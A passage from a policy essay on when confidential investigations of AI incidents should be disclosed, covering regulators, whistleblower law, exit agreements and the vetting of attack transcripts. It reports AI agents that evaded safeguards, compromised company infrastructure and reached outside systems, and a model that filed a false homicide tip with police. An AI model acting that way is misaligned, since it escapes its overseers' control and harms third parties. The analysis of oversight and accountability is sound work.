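Confidentiality should give way if investigators use it to conceal wrongdoing. To justify disclosure on this ground, a critic should show that the investigators have something to lose, that specific evidence contradicts their account or reveals a gap in it, and that nobody independent can check the information they hold.

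Setting confidentiality aside should require evidence. Every developer that investigates itself has something to lose, and every confidential inquiry withholds something, so there are always grounds for suspicion. If suspicion alone were enough, a competitor could end the confidentiality of any inquiry by making an accusation.

OpenAI's critics had some evidence by September 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had apparently decided not to disclose its agents' use of a German wiki, and that outside researchers thought employees had probably known about the activity and shut the agents down. It also reported that the terms OpenAI set for METR and Redwood excluded a separate compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, which continued after the period the two groups examined. Two days later, US Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Altman that the agents' campaign to evade safeguards was larger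 than OpenAI had disclosed. He also cited reports that the company had restricted independent auditing.

OpenAI's public account left out a significant event, which is reason enough for someone outside the company to look at the files. The omission doesn't prove deliberate concealment, since OpenAI had classed the wiki episode as misalignment rather than as a security incident.

An independent inspector could make it unnecessary to publish the whole file. She could read it and say publicly whether the developer's account was complete. If it wasn't, she could publish the missing facts and name the executives who decided to leave them out. Interviews with engineers who had no part in that decision could stay confidential.

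Legislators have tried a weaker remedy. On 3 August, the leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee announced that they had asked OpenAI for a briefing, including on why it had not noticed the agents' activity sooner (House Homeland Security Committee, *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident*, 2026). A briefing reaches fewer people than publication, but the company chooses what to include. For an inspection to avoid this problem, the inspector would have to choose the files herself.

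### A bill before the report

By 23 July, two days after OpenAI's first post and five weeks before its technical report, members of Congress had proposed an AI Kill Switch Act. It would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down or slow dangerous AI models, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Cyber Incident Spurs US 'AI Kill Switch' Legislation* (2026).

Waiting for an inquiry's final report deprives lawmakers of a fact they need if they will decide before the inquiry ends, the fact could change their decision, and they can't learn it elsewhere. The warning signs of late May were such a fact. The power to shut down a model is useful only if someone recognises the danger in time, and OpenAI's leaders had not understood the warnings. Lawmakers who knew this in July might have paid more attention to who receives an alert and who must act on it.

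This ground could apply to any inquiry at any time, because some legislature is always considering a bill. Early findings can also lead to bad laws that stay in force after the findings are corrected. A law based on OpenAI's July explanation of the agents' motive might have focused on hiding test answers. This ground should therefore apply only when a decision has a known date, and only to facts that investigators have already checked. They could publish those facts with a list of important questions still open. A private briefing may be enough for a sensitive detail, but voters can't use information that only their representatives have heard.

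The Philadelphia incident shows how little an investigation may need to disclose. FOX 29's *Anthropic AI test generates fake homicide tip on Philly police website* reports that the city plans to explore new regulation at every level of government. CNA's *Anthropic AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia police website* notes that Pennsylvania's law on false reports covers "a person" who knowingly gives them. The law therefore fits an AI model badly. Legislators who want to change it need to know what Anthropic had told the model to do. Anthropic's report says that the instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts and entering personal data, but did not rule out submitting forms. Anthropic could publish this without identifying the person who wrote the instructions.

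### What staff may disclose, and to whom

Often only the developer's staff know that there is a reason to disclose. California's SB 53 protects some of them. A frontier developer may not punish a "covered employee", or use a contract to silence one, for disclosing information if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that:

- the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk; or
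- the developer has broken SB 53 itself.

The employee may tell the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with the authority to investigate or correct the problem. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

These protections are narrow. They cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which may not include the engineer who set up the filter in the invented case. Her agent's visit to an accounting firm also falls far short of a catastrophic risk. If she thought her employer had broken some other law, California's general whistleblower statute could protect a report to a government agency. But SB 53 doesn't list journalists, victims or outside evaluators as recipients of protected reports, so it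 would do little to help the three researchers who reportedly left OpenAI after sharing confidential information with an evaluator.

EU law protects public disclosure in more situations. Its Whistleblower Directive now covers breaches of the AI Act. It protects a person who goes public if the authorities failed to act on an earlier report, if the person reasonably believes the public is in imminent danger, or if an authority may be colluding with the wrongdoer. The last two conditions closely match the grounds of continuing danger and concealment.

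The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced with bipartisan support in May 2025, would extend protection across the United States. According to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by the nonprofit AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), the bill would protect good-faith reports of dangers such as security vulnerabilities, override restrictive confidentiality agreements and let whistleblowers sue in federal court even if they had agreed to private arbitration. Those who won could receive double back pay. AIWI describes the bill as still moving through Congress. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

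A dispute at OpenAI in 2024 contributed to both laws. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left in April and refused to sign an exit agreement that would have barred him from criticising the company. He expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. In May, the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had been pressing departing staff to sign such agreements, which also forbade them to mention that the agreements existed. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the terms risked losing shares they had already earned. More than 500 people may have signed.

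OpenAI then said it had not cancelled anyone's earned shares and would not do so. It removed the non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit agreements and released former staff from them, except where the company had made the same promise in return. Anthropic dropped similar terms. OpenAI also published a policy on raising concerns, in which it prohibits retaliation and tells staff they may report to government agencies.

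Outsiders still know little about how such policies work in practice. AIWI's *AI Companies*, an undated comparison of six developers, found that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy, and that none published results such as the number of reports resolved. One insider said in AIWI's anonymous survey that they expected "subtle, indirect consequences" from using official channels. AIWI campaigns for whistleblowers, and a few quotations can't show how common this fear is. But if a manager retaliates by quietly giving someone duller work, that is hard to detect under any of these laws.

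### Clauses that protect an inquiry or silence a witness

Kokotajlo kept his freedom to criticise OpenAI but remained bound by the confidentiality agreement he signed when he joined. A company can reasonably ask staff to protect its trade secrets and the evidence in an ongoing inquiry, but a ban on criticism mainly protects its reputation.

An engineer who gives evidence to an internal inquiry may have to sign something too. These terms determine whether it protects the inquiry or silences her:

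| Term | Protects the inquiry | Silences the witness |
|---|---|---|
| What she must keep secret | What investigators told her, and other people's evidence | What she saw herself |
| Whom she may still tell | Regulators, police, legislators and her own lawyer | Nobody |
| How long it lasts | Until the final report, or a fixed date if there is none | For life |
| Her opinions | Unrestricted | No criticism of the company |
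| The agreement itself | She may show it to anyone | She may not mention it |
| Penalty | Removal from the inquiry, or compensation for a proven loss | Loss of shares she has already earned |

The most important term in an engineer's confidentiality agreement is the list of people she may still tell, because it gives her a lawful way to speak up if the inquiry itself is corrupt. US law already permits some of these disclosures. A company may not use a confidentiality agreement to stop someone reporting a possible securities violation to the Securities and Exchange Commission. In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Commission that the company's agreements did this. Federal law also protects people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected crime or other breach of the law. The agreement should list these exceptions, because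 an engineer who has to find them herself may decide that silence is safer.

The term covering her own observations is harder to settle. Investigators have a good reason to ask her not to discuss what she saw until they have interviewed her colleagues, because witnesses who talk to each other can influence one another's memories. A few weeks should be long enough for the interviews, and the request shouldn't stop her from speaking to a regulator.

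### Does public questioning improve an investigation?

Outside experts can notice what investigators have missed or been told to leave out, as the researchers who rebuilt the deleted wiki pages did. In a letter to OpenAI, Representative Casar's office mentions a separate incident that the outside evaluator Irregular had identified.

Critics can also challenge how a developer frames its own failure, but how well they do so depends on the facts they have. A guest on PBS's *Amanpour and Company* objected to talk of agents "going rogue", arguing that OpenAI had built models with these abilities, given them an ambiguous goal and failed to monitor them. This argument shifts attention from the models' behaviour to the company's choices, which are easier to regulate. But the same discussion repeated an explanation that METR and Redwood found to be mostly wrong, that the agents had wanted the answers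 to the test.

Disclosing more facts increases the danger, because a complete transcript of a successful attack is close to a set of instructions for repeating it. But anyone could ask many of the best questions, such as whether OpenAI had seen earlier warnings or who had set the limits of the outside review, without knowing how the agents got in.

Some questions do require the transcripts, such as whether the agents' reasoning supports the developer's account of their motive. A small group of vetted experts could examine these. Suppose each expert who reads a transcript has an independent 10% chance of spotting an important error and a 0.5% chance of leaking something dangerous. With 20 readers, there is an 88% chance that at least one finds the error and about a 10% chance of a leak. With 200 readers, someone will almost certainly find the error, but the chance of a leak rises to 63%. These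 numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the benefit of adding readers levels off while the risk is still climbing.

The calculation also assumes that the right people are in the group. Probably nobody would have chosen an expert on a little-used German wiki. To reach people like that, a developer could publish the network addresses and account names its agents had used and when they used them, as security teams often do after an ordinary cyberattack. Anyone could then search their own logs for traces of the agents, and the developer wouldn't have to reveal how the agents had got in or which other organisations they had reached.
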